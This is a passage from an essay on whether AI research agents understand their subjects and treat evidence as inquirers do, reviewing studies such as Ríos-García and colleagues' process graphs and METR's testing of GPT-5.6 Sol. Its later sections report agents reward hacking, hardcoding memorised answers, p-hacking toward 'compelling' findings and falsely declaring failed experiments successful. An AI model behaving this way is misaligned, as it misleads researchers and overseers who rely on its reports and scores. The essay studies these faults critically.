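Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, think the problem was how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It had to learn this from the data, and learned it badly. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that its internal map showed a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud of points, and a network that cannot measure distances is unlikely to find a law about them.

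Liu and colleagues instead gave small transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. To get from Kepler to Newton, they had to restrict the networks to the most recent positions. A standard approximation shows why this might help. If $\mathbf{r}(t)$ is the planet's position and $\Delta t$ is a short interval, then

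$$\mathbf{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\mathbf{r}(t) - \mathbf{r}(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}(t)}{\|\mathbf{r}(t)\|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms on the right carry the planet straight on at its present speed, and the last is the pull of the sun. Given a long record of positions, a network can fit an ellipse to them and use it to predict the next one. The last few positions alone cover very little of the ellipse, so a network that has only those predicts better by computing the sun's pull. Liu and colleagues report that networks limited in this way learn to represent forces.

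This shows that training a transformer on prediction does not prevent it from learning a law. It is weaker evidence that a machine could find a law nobody had thought of. Krenn and colleagues had warned that people who build systems to rediscover known laws know what they are looking for, and may let this influence the design without noticing. Liu and colleagues say that Newton's mechanics inspired them to shorten the record. But the idea that the immediate future depends on the immediate past applies to much of physics, so they did not simply give the networks the answer. Their study concerns small networks trained on orbits, so it does not show how a recent language model would do on the test that o3 and the others mostly failed.

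### Structure inside the model

Experiments with the board game Othello have produced evidence on both sides. Chen and colleagues describe a network that learned the game only from lists of moves, with no description of the board. Researchers could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal states, using a simple classifier called a probe. On a model-based account of understanding, the network seems to have begun to understand the game.

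Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello networks, and found that ones which almost always chose legal moves made poor use of the board when they had to learn something new about it. When the researchers trained a network to write down the whole board, it often misplaced pieces in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. It had tracked the board only as closely as it needed to predict moves. This is compatible with a probe finding the board in a network, since a probe can pick up information that the network hardly uses. A similar network trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but when researchers reconstructed its map of the city, they found impossible streets.

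*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the most detailed philosophical case for understanding based on internal structure. It sorts other researchers' findings into three grades of understanding and tests no models itself. A model has conceptual understanding of something if a single direction among its internal states connects the many ways that thing can appear. For silver, these might include the English word, the symbol Ag and a description of a shiny metal. Understanding the state of the world requires the model to connect such concepts into facts and update them as the world changes, as the ion agent would if it registered that the precipitate had dissolved. A model has principled understanding if it replaces memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects them.

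Arithmetic on a clock face illustrates principled understanding. Five hours after nine o'clock, it is two o'clock. A network could memorise every such sum in its training data, or it could develop a general mechanism for adding hours that also works on sums it has not seen. Networks sometimes memorise first and switch to the general mechanism much later in training, which researchers call grokking. The switch resembles going from LOOK-UP to EQUATION.

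This is a good reply to the claim that a model trained to predict text can contain nothing but a table of phrases. How much understanding it establishes depends on whether the model uses the mechanism to produce its answers. Chen and colleagues point out that we would hesitate to say somebody understood gravity if she constantly misapplied Newton's law, even if scans showed that her brain encoded it. The most useful experiments therefore change an internal state and check whether the model's answers change to match, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they replaced soccer with rugby. A similar experiment on the ion agent would alter whatever represents the ammonia and test whether the agent still expected the precipitate to dissolve.

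### Credit for a skill

In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) argues that an ability amounts to understanding only if the agent deserves credit for it. Seeing what is in front of you is an ability but not an achievement, whereas a radiologist who can spot a tumour in an X-ray had to learn how through deliberate practice. On Stuart's account, an agent has pragmatic understanding of a system if it has the skills to manipulate the system reliably for its own goals and is responsible for having gained them. Giving a good scientific explanation also takes skill, so he thinks that an agent without pragmatic understanding will often lack explanatory understanding too.

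Stuart concludes that present AI has none. To be responsible for something, an agent has to be aware of the consequences of its actions and in control of them. AlphaFold isn't aware of what a protein is, and he thinks algorithms in general are sets of rules, which cannot act. He relies on what he takes to be the majority view among philosophers of AI, without claiming to prove it, and admits that it is controversial.

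AlphaFold is an easy case for him because it only turns sequences into shapes. A research agent, however, chooses its next step based on what has happened so far, and it arguably has aims. It also seems wrong to make credit a condition of understanding. A student who woke up after a bump on the head with a complete grasp of thermodynamics would deserve no praise for it, but if she could explain why engines lose heat and design a better one, it would be odd to deny that she understood them. Deserving praise or blame is part of being answerable for one's work, and an agent could understand the chemistry without being answerable for its work.

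### Understanding silver and understanding the study

All these accounts are mainly about understanding a subject, such as gravity or silver. A research agent also has a study to understand, including what question the study is meant to settle and why each step helps settle it. It could understand either one without the other.

Suppose Liu and colleagues' network does represent forces and could answer any what-if question about orbits that we could express in coordinates. It would then understand orbits on both the model-based and the ability-based accounts. But it receives positions and returns positions, and it has no way to represent that anybody is curious about them. A language model could have a similar limitation that is harder to notice. It might be able to explain everything about silver chloride without seeing why it matters that the bottle of water came from the wrong mine.

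The opposite case is more familiar, because people usually study things they don't yet understand. Kepler knew that he was trying to find out how the planets move, although he had no law of gravitation. In a made-up example, an agent has to find out which of five powders, labelled only A to E, slows the growth of a mould. Even knowing nothing about how any of them might work, it could still see that all the dishes should be equally warm, that one dish should have no powder in it, and that a dish which dried out over the weekend is no use. It may find that powder C works and still have no idea why.

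The agent needs to know a little about the subject. If it didn't realise that warmth affects mould, it would not see why the dishes should be equally warm. Anscombe's man at the pump likewise needs a rough idea of how poison gets from the well to the house. But the agent needs much less knowledge for this than it would need to explain what powder C does.

Barman and colleagues' three kinds of question can be asked about the study as well as the mould. We could ask the agent what the study is meant to find out, why one dish has no powder, and what we should conclude if the mould in that dish died too. An agent that had read thousands of scientific papers might answer all of these from memory, and Mancoridis and colleagues' results suggest we shouldn't assume that a model that can define a control will use one. It would be more convincing if the agent set up the powder-free dish without being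 told to, and looked for another cause when the mould in it died.

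## Do AI research agents treat evidence as inquirers do?

An agent that looks for another cause when its control fails is using evidence to guide its work. Researchers can measure how often agents do this by studying what they write and do during a run. Most tests of research agents use outcome evaluation, which is based only on the final answer, so an agent that guesses "silver" gets the same mark as one that works it out. Process evaluation is based on how the agent reached its answer. Ríos-García and colleagues, who devised the ion exercise, used both.

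They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight domains. In three of these, the agent had to find out something hidden: the ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule from its spectra, or the layout of a circuit from resistance measurements. In four others, such as running a molecular simulation or operating a real atomic force microscope, the procedure was largely known in advance. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule within a budget, fell in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each ran in two simple scaffolds. One, called ReAct, prompts the model to write out its reasoning as it goes, and the other just lets it call tools.

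The agents did much better when a task had a known procedure. In the ReAct scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the surface of a catalyst correctly every time. It identified the ions in only 60 percent of runs on the easiest version of the ion identification task and 28 percent on the hardest. GPT-4o built the surface in 87 percent of runs and almost never identified the ions.

### From a run to a graph

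To study how the agents reached their answers, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn just over 600 of the ReAct runs into graphs, each a set of points connected by arrows. Each point has one of six labels. A hypothesis is a claim about the answer that the agent could still revise, while a commitment is something it has settled on and refuses to revise. A test is any action that seeks information, evidence is whatever a tool returns, and a judgement is an interpretation of the evidence that goes beyond repeating it. The sixth label is for the final answer. Claude had to support every point and arrow with a quotation from the run.

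Suppose the ion agent adds hydrochloric acid and gets a white precipitate. The graph has an arrow from that test to that evidence. The agent writes that silver, lead or mercury could explain the precipitate, which is a judgement, and guesses lead, which is a hypothesis. An arrow runs from the lead hypothesis to the next test, adding ammonia, and another runs from that test to the evidence that the precipitate dissolved. The agent writes that lead chloride would not have dissolved. An arrow marked "contradicts" runs from this judgement to the lead hypothesis, and an arrow marked "updates to" runs from lead to a new hypothesis, silver. The agent then adds nitric acid to see whether the precipitate comes back. It does, and the agent submits "silver".

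Ríos-García and colleagues searched the graphs for fixed patterns, some good and some bad. One good pattern is revision after refutation, such as the step from lead to silver. Another is several independent tests of one hypothesis, which the graph would contain if the agent also took a fresh portion of the sample and added potassium chromate, which gives a red-brown precipitate with silver. The bad patterns are mostly missing arrows. If the agent recorded that the precipitate had dissolved but never used the fact, the graph would contain evidence not taken up. If it never tested its hypothesis, the graph would contain an untested claim.

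The table gives the percentage of runs that contained each pattern.

| Pattern | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Claim left untested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Beliefs never updated | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revision after refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

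Some individual runs are hard to excuse. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for a list of molecules with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and received 20, including the correct one, but ignored the list and guessed structures one by one. In another, it proposed that the compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. One simulated signal came from six hydrogen atoms, but the corresponding signal in the real spectrum came from three, and the agent wrote that the compound was therefore not an isopropyl ester. It submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, reasoning that simulations can contain errors. Those errors mainly affect where a signal falls, not the number of hydrogens, which follows from the structure.

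The patterns were much the same whatever the task. Bad patterns outnumbered good ones in every domain, and the balance did not shift as the tasks became harder. This seems to be the study's best evidence, because it compares the agents with themselves, and an inquirer should work differently when there is something hidden to find out. (The tasks with something hidden did produce more patterns overall, both good and bad, so the agents were not completely insensitive to the difference.)

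### How much the percentages show

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that these agents carry out scientific workflows without reasoning scientifically. The percentages support this conclusion less strongly than they first appear to.

The 68 percent figure is the easiest to misread because it is the share of runs in which agents ignored evidence at least once, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains. A long run gives an agent many chances to do so. If an agent made 15 observations and had a 7 percent chance of not using each one, about two thirds of its runs would contain an unused observation. The annotating model also had to count everything a tool returned as evidence, apparently including a message that a file had been saved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most successful model but had the highest rate of unused evidence. It also tended to make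 the most tool calls.

The figures for beliefs never updated and for revision after refutation are nearly the same fact counted twice. If 71 percent of runs contained no revision, 29 percent contained one, and in almost all of those the revision followed a refutation. Neither figure tells us how often an agent changed its mind when it should have, because an agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise. Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that even when the evidence clearly counts against a line of investigation, the AI refuses to change its hypothesis or plan. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a refuted hypothesis in 41 percent of its runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23 percent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 21 and 24 percent. These models sometimes changed their minds for good reasons and sometimes didn't. (The appendix also contains much lower figures for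 such revisions, 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1 percent for GPT-4o, but these do not fit the published total of 26 percent.)

Good chemistry can also produce some of the bad patterns. An agent that first thinks of silver when the precipitate dissolves in ammonia, and then submits silver as its answer, has probably left a claim untested by this standard, even though the ammonia result already provided the needed evidence. In one of the published examples, an agent inferred several pieces of a molecule from one spectrum and then requested a mass spectrum. The annotation counts the pieces as untested, but many chemists would also request the mass spectrum next, because the molecule's mass helps show whether the pieces add up. It is also unsurprising that few runs contained several independent tests of one hypothesis, given the small sample in the ion exercise.

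One of the tested models did the annotation, which is a natural concern. Three experts checked its work on 25 runs. They agreed with it on 95.7 percent of items and with one another on 92.6 percent. However, they accepted nearly everything, so they would have agreed most of the time even if each had marked errors at random. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was only 0.07 among the experts. Ríos-García and colleagues consider kappa misleading when one label is so common and prefer an adjusted version, which gave 0.85. Both values make sense if the experts found few errors but not the same ones.

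A bigger problem is that the experts seem to have judged the arrows and points the annotating model drew, whereas unused evidence and untested claims appear as missing arrows. The model had instructions to omit an arrow whenever it was uncertain. It also read each run in overlapping stretches of 20 messages, while the agent wrote an average of 39 messages per ion run. If an agent used a result much later, or referred to it vaguely, the graph could wrongly show that the agent had ignored it.

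The graphs also contain only what the agents wrote down. An agent might use a result without mentioning it, just as a chemist might look at a test tube and choose the next step without comment. It might also write convincing reasoning that has little to do with its answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, cited in Science News, compares this to someone on the phone with a fitness trainer who makes the sounds of exercise without exercising. He and others have found that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still reach correct answers.

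To test whether an agent uses evidence it doesn't mention, researchers could change a result and check whether the agent's answer changes. Suppose an agent adds ammonia to a precipitate and never mentions what happened. If it answers "silver" when the precipitate dissolves and "lead" when the precipitate stays, with everything else the same, it has used the result, regardless of what the graph contains.

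We also don't know what the percentages would be for people, so it is hard to say whether 68 percent is high. Ríos-García and colleagues compared the agents with one another, not with chemists thinking aloud through the same tasks. Students, too, fill laboratory notebooks with observations they never use.

The models are also old. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Science News notes that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, had not yet been tested. GPT-OSS-120B may be an exception, since Ríos-García and colleagues attribute its long outputs to its use of reasoning tokens. But 41 percent of its runs contained malformed responses, such as tool calls with broken formatting, so its results are weak evidence of what reasoning models can do.

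The remaining findings are still significant because inquiry requires evidence to guide the agent, and in many of these runs it did so only occasionally. This supports the claim that these agents were unreliable inquirers, but not the stronger claim in the study's title. An agent that switches from lead to silver because of the ammonia, and then tests silver, is reasoning scientifically in that run.

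### Model, scaffold and borrowed steps

Ríos-García and colleagues also investigated whether success depended more on the model or on the scaffold. They tested each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain with multiple-choice questions, then used the scores in a statistical model to explain which runs succeeded. In their abstract, they attribute 41.4 percent of the explained variance to the base model and 1.5 percent to the scaffold. In the body of the paper, however, 41.4 percent is the share for measured reasoning ability alone, and adding knowledge brings the model's share to 45.2 percent. With either figure, the choice of model mattered far more than the scaffold.

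They infer that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning. But they compared only two similar, minimal scaffolds, which were very unlikely to produce a large difference. They acknowledge that they did not try separate planners, better memory or several agents that criticise one another.

In another experiment, the researchers had agents continue earlier runs, using tasks on which an agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The scaffold replayed either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two, including the tool calls, and the agent continued as if it had taken those steps itself. In the domains with a known route, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. In ion identification, the spectra tasks and synthesis planning, the rate rose only when the agent received nearly the whole run.

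This might mean that good reasoning can't be passed on in small pieces, or only that the first steps of a successful ion run contain little that helps. Those steps might be reading the list of reagents and adding acid, which unsuccessful runs do too. In a simulation task, by contrast, the first steps might reveal which file to use.

Replaying nearly all of a failed run had a more striking effect. Success fell to 12 percent or less in the ion and spectra tasks, but stayed at 40 percent or more in a task predicting the properties of materials. Ríos-García and colleagues think that mistaken reasoning anchors the agent. That is plausible, and such anchoring would be a serious fault in an inquirer. In the ion task, though, the replay also used up part of the sample, so even an excellent chemist might not have recovered.

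They also calculated the chance that an agent would succeed in all $k$ attempts at a task, which is $p^k$ if each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. On tasks where the agent had to find out something hidden, this chance fell below 10 percent by the fourth attempt. A low figure was likely, because the researchers had chosen tasks with mixed results, and an agent that succeeds half the time has only a 6 percent chance of four successes in a row. The calculation confirms that the agents were unreliable but doesn't explain why.

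### Right answers with the wrong physics

It is harder to blame missing arrows when an agent's explanation conflicts with its own numbers. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave coding agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle. The short stretch of its path that lights up the detector directly produces a sharp burst of early photons, followed by a thin tail of late ones. An electron produces a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One good way to tell them apart is the fraction of photons that arrive almost immediately after the first:

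$$f_{\text{early}}(W) = \frac{\text{number of photons that arrive within } W \text{ of the first}}{\text{total number of photons}}$$

with $W$ at about one nanosecond. This fraction is higher for muons.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.6 received only the question, and none found this measure. Three came close by computing the fraction of photons that arrived in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's own duration. At a distance of 10 metres, this fraction separated the particles well, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that the compact shower gave electrons a sharper leading edge.

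The explanation was wrong. In the same data, 37 percent of a muon's photons arrived in the first nanosecond, compared with 17 percent of an electron's. The agents' measure was higher for electrons because an electron event contains about eight times as many photons, so it is more likely to include a few very late ones. These lengthen the event, so most of its photons fall in the first quarter of its duration, which doesn't show that they arrived sooner. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the difference in the agents' measure disappeared.

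Eulig calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". It occurred in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. The abstract of *Position* on the ICML website gives 4 of 8 for Gemini, probably because it counts a run that the full paper classes as an ordinary failure. In that run, the agent claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, but its method did hardly better than chance at that distance.

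In another version of the task, Eulig gave five agents some misleading background, including a claim that electrons should have the higher early fraction. All five computed the fraction, found the opposite and said so, as an inquirer should. But one of them then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and defended it by claiming that geometry alone spreads a muon's light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres. The agent's instructions included calculating the early fraction, which exposed the mistake about electrons, but not checking the claim about geometry.

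Some agents also had the right physics and failed to use it. Eulig gave five more Claude Opus 4.6 agents a procedure that included testing at three distances and asking what could be wrong with their conclusions. Two of them correctly explained why muons produce late photons, but neither chose the narrow window that follows from this explanation, much like the models that defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. None of the five defended a result with the wrong physics, whereas three of the five agents given only the question did. However, three of the agents with the procedure avoided the risk by just counting photons, without offering a mechanism. Both Gemini runs with the procedure did defend a result with the wrong physics. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that instructions can make more difference than the comparison of two minimal scaffolds implied.

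Eulig proposes a simple form of process evaluation, which involves working out what the agent's explanation predicts in conditions the agent did not rely on, then checking that prediction. This would have exposed four of the seven cases, often with data the agent already had. Comparing the agents' measure with the established one exposes the other three, but this requires already knowing the right answer. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven was not a real test of them. Eulig also classified the runs alone, used a single simulation, and claims only that the fault exists, not that it is common.

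### Giving up too soon

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set newer agents a much more open task. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on one question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. One of the researchers who wrote each paper then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

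Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed to review the literature, run hundreds of experiments and repair crashing machines, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers objected instead to small, hand-picked datasets, experiments with no clear rationale, conclusions that did not follow, and dense writing. They also found little that was new. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

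These agents dropped promising hypotheses after experiments too small to settle the matter, which is almost the opposite of the fault that worried Ríos-García and colleagues, whose agents tended to keep a hypothesis whatever happened. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after 5. In the graphs described earlier, dropping a hypothesis this way could count as a revision after refutation, one of the good patterns, because an arrow from evidence to a hypothesis records only that the agent connected them. The graphs can therefore miss whether the evidence was strong enough, and judging that is a large part of treating evidence as an inquirer does.

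Each agent could also send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which had only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. In its last review of the paper on tables, the reviewer objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that nothing would work, which is close to what Nguyen said. The agents mostly responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they did not change the direction of the research. One outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

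The two agents did some things well. The agent working on personas compared its method with a rival on equal terms and dropped its main claim when the result overturned it. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make a better story; if anything, the agents replaced attractive claims with dull ones.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and found nearly all the same faults, so the faults are probably not peculiar to one model. But the sample was only two papers, and the reviewers, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Neither this study nor Eulig's repeats the analysis of graphs, so neither shows whether newer models ignore evidence less often than GPT-4o did.

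Leading conferences reject scientists' papers all the time, so rejection is also a harsh test of whether somebody is doing science. The original researchers had months, and a doctoral student with six days might well hand in an underpowered study too. But the agent working on tables revised its paper through ten rounds of review, each ending in a weak rejection, and finished with 59 percent of its model budget unspent. A student in that position would probably have tried something else.

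## Is a research agent trying to find something out, or to satisfy the task?

The agent that stopped with over half its budget unused had been asked to produce a paper, and it may have stopped because the paper was finished. If it still wanted to know whether some signal would work, it could have kept looking. But it had concluded that none would, so it may instead have stopped because it thought it had the answer. We can't tell from a single run which explanation is right, though the way developers train these systems gives some reason to suspect the first.

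### Three aims that earn the same marks

In reinforcement learning, a program scores some tasks by checking the answer, while people or another model score others by rating how good the answer looks. An agent trained this way might learn to try to find the answer, get a high score, or win the approval of whoever reads its report.

In a well-designed ion exercise, an agent will run the same tests whether it wants the answer, the marks or the user's approval. These aims lead to different behavior only when something goes wrong. Suppose the marking program has a bug and accepts any report that mentions the right ion somewhere. An agent that wants marks will list every ion it can think of. Or suppose the user has said she hopes for silver, and the precipitate is too faint to be conclusive. An agent that wants approval has a reason to report silver, while one that wants the answer has a reason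 to run another test.

Getting a high score by a route that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking. Training can encourage it even if flaws in the marking are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 5 percent of the training tasks contain a flaw that guarantees full marks to any agent that exploits it. An agent that always works honestly succeeds 60 percent of the time. Another agent does the same except that it exploits the flaws, so its success rate is

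$$0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.62.$$

Training will slightly favour the second agent, although the two behave identically on 95 percent of the tasks. If honest work succeeds only 10 percent of the time, exploiting the flaws in the other 5 percent raises the success rate from 0.10 to 0.145, a 45 percent increase. The incentive to exploit flaws is therefore greatest where honest work is least likely to succeed, as it is in much research.

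The second agent may just have picked up the habit of using a shortcut when there is one, without wanting marks in any rich sense. Whether or not it wants them, its good behaviour on sound tasks is little evidence of what it will do on a flawed one.

### When cheating counts as success

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

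METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then had no data. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours.

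METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond what its tasks can measure, and the lowest may be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. The scores alone can't show how much of the work the model could do, let alone what it was trying to do.

These were coding tasks, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges cheating and fabrication in its own documentation for the model. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

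*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a smaller case that is closer to research. Two agents, running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each tried to improve a program that processed data on Quran recitation. Each agent had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. Lower scores were better, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.007 against Claude's 0.078. But GPT-5.5's programs contained between 19 and 41 six-digit numbers, while Claude's contained none. The study counts these numbers as memorised answers, though a few may be legitimate constants. Memorised answers improve the score on the test data but don't help with new data.

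### Asking for a compelling finding

Cheating on a coding task usually breaks a written rule, but an agent can do bad science without breaking any explicit rule. For example, it can p-hack, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result and then reporting that one. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is at most 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, so a single planned test of a treatment that does nothing will produce a significant result 5 percent of the time.

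Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether agents do this. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, in which the programme had no effect. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The agents could choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the analysis. Their instructions were to give the team one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, to explain their choice and to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

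Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54 percent of trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 percent, and GPT-6-Luna in 97 of 99. If the 18 measurements were independent, an analyst who tested each once would find at least one significant result in $1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 60$ percent of trials. Claude could therefore have reached its rate by running only the obvious tests and picking the best result, but Luna must have searched more widely. Luna also reported significant results at almost the same rate with real data from three published studies, to which the researchers had added a treatment that had no effect.

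The tests themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's programs on new data with no effect, about 5 percent of the results were significant, as expected. Luna went wrong by choosing which test to report after seeing the results.

They measured this by starting Luna again from scratch, many times, on random tenths of the data. Let $p$ be the p-value that the agent originally reported. Let $a_1$ be the share of reruns in which it chose the same analysis when that analysis looked at least as favourable as $p$, and $a_0$ the share when it looked less favourable. The corrected p-value is

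$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}.$$

If the agent's choice does not depend on the result, $a_1$ and $a_0$ are equal and the p-value stays the same. Across all simulated trials, $a_1$ was 10.1 percent and $a_0$ was 0.31 percent. With those rates, a reported p-value of 0.01 would become about 0.25, which is too high to count as evidence. The correction lowered the rate of false findings to about 5 percent, but it was very imprecise for many individual trials because Luna rarely chose the same analysis twice.

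Like the earlier test of intention, this one changes whether an analysis gives a good result and checks whether the agent still chooses it. An agent that picked employment because an employment programme ought to affect employment would pick it about equally often whether or not it gave a good result. Luna was about 30 times more likely to choose an analysis when it looked favourable.

The team asked for something compelling, so one could argue that the agents did what they were asked. Reporting the most striking pattern in a dataset is not dishonest if the report calls it exploratory. But a good statistician given the same request would have told the team that nothing in the data was compelling, or at least how many things she had tried. The agents did try to correct for the number of analyses. Gunsilius and colleagues show that these corrections fail because the agent decides which analyses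 to count after looking at the data.

What an agent writes about its own restraint is also a poor guide. In data on immigration and support for welfare, Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5 provides some evidence on the other side. When it had to find the most statistically compelling result in data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, it chose the same analysis whatever the result, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its analysis when it looked favourable. (The minimum wage study is so famous that Claude may just have remembered the usual analysis.)

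A researcher can push an agent toward satisfying the task without meaning to. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gives the example of a senior researcher who asks an agent to "make sure our reproduction aligns with the published findings." If the numbers don't match, the agent should say so. But an agent that aims to satisfy the request has a reason to look for another defensible analysis that brings its numbers closer to the published ones.

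### Declaring success

Some research agents have reported success when their experiments had plainly failed. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to take a machine learning idea from hypothesis to published paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning, evaluation and outlining, and Claude Code wrote the programs and the papers. Three of the four attempts failed.

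In some experiments the measured error was exactly zero, or the reward signal was only a placeholder. Both are signs of a broken experiment, but the agents described such results as "successful hypothesis validation." They drafted claims of a "first ever comprehensive assessment" when the results were statistically invalid. When the work became difficult, they simplified it. One project was supposed to build a new kind of planning system, but training kept running out of time, and the agents gradually replaced the planned system with a basic standard method.

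Trehan and Chopra suspect that the false claims of success come from training on human ratings, which rewards models for being agreeable and helpful rather than sceptical. This is plausible, but they did not test it. An agent that didn't understand what a zero error meant would have made the same claims even if its training had not rewarded agreeableness. The models are also fairly old, and Trehan and Chopra observed the faults but did not count how often they occurred.

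The attempt that succeeded ended in a negative result. The agents tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training, by asking the model the same thing several times and measuring how much its answers differed in meaning. They expected a jailbreak to produce inconsistent answers. When the method failed, they investigated why and found that well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time, so the method treats the prompt as safe. A conference for papers written mainly by AI accepted the paper as a borderline case, one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions. However, people had chosen the idea, adjusted the prompts along the way and toned down overoptimistic claims in the paper. The attempt is therefore good evidence that agents can pursue a negative result, but weaker evidence that they would have reported it soberly by themselves.

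### People under pressure to publish

Scientists also drop outcomes that showed nothing, stop collecting data when the result looks good, and describe a disappointing study as promising. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes false findings caused by a lack of skill from those caused by a lack of integrity. It notes that researchers who study human p-hacking usually assume that scientists have the skill to find the truth but that pressure leads them away from it.

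There is a good argument that agents differ from such people only in degree. Journals prefer significant results, so researchers whose habits produce more of them get more jobs and train more students. A field can come to p-hack in this way without anybody deciding to deceive. This process is a lot like reinforcement learning with a flawed score, and language models have also been trained on the resulting papers.

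The best argument that a scientist and a research agent differ in kind is that pressure on a scientist usually works against an aim she already has. She may have gone into medical research to learn why a disease kills people. When she leaves an outcome out of her paper, she knows that it matters, and she would want to see it if her own child needed the drug. An agent may have no earlier aim for the pressure to corrupt, because training on scores may have produced whatever aims it has.

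This argument works well for the CoinRun agent, which learned everything it knew from rewards. It is less convincing for a language model, which first learned from a great deal of text by people who wanted to find things out, and may have acquired some of their aims. The argument also doesn't apply to every person. A student whose first laboratory had never reported a null result might learn to want only significant results, which would put her in much the same position as the agent. The important question is whether the person or agent has an aim of finding things out that could resist the pressure. We can usually assume that a scientist does, but we need evidence that a research agent does.

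An agent has one practical advantage over an economist. Gunsilius and colleagues could run Luna hundreds of times on slightly different data, and it kept no memory of earlier runs. But an agent can also try dozens of analyses in the time an economist takes to try one, and every copy of it is likely to make the same mistakes.

### Is choosing the question the hard part?

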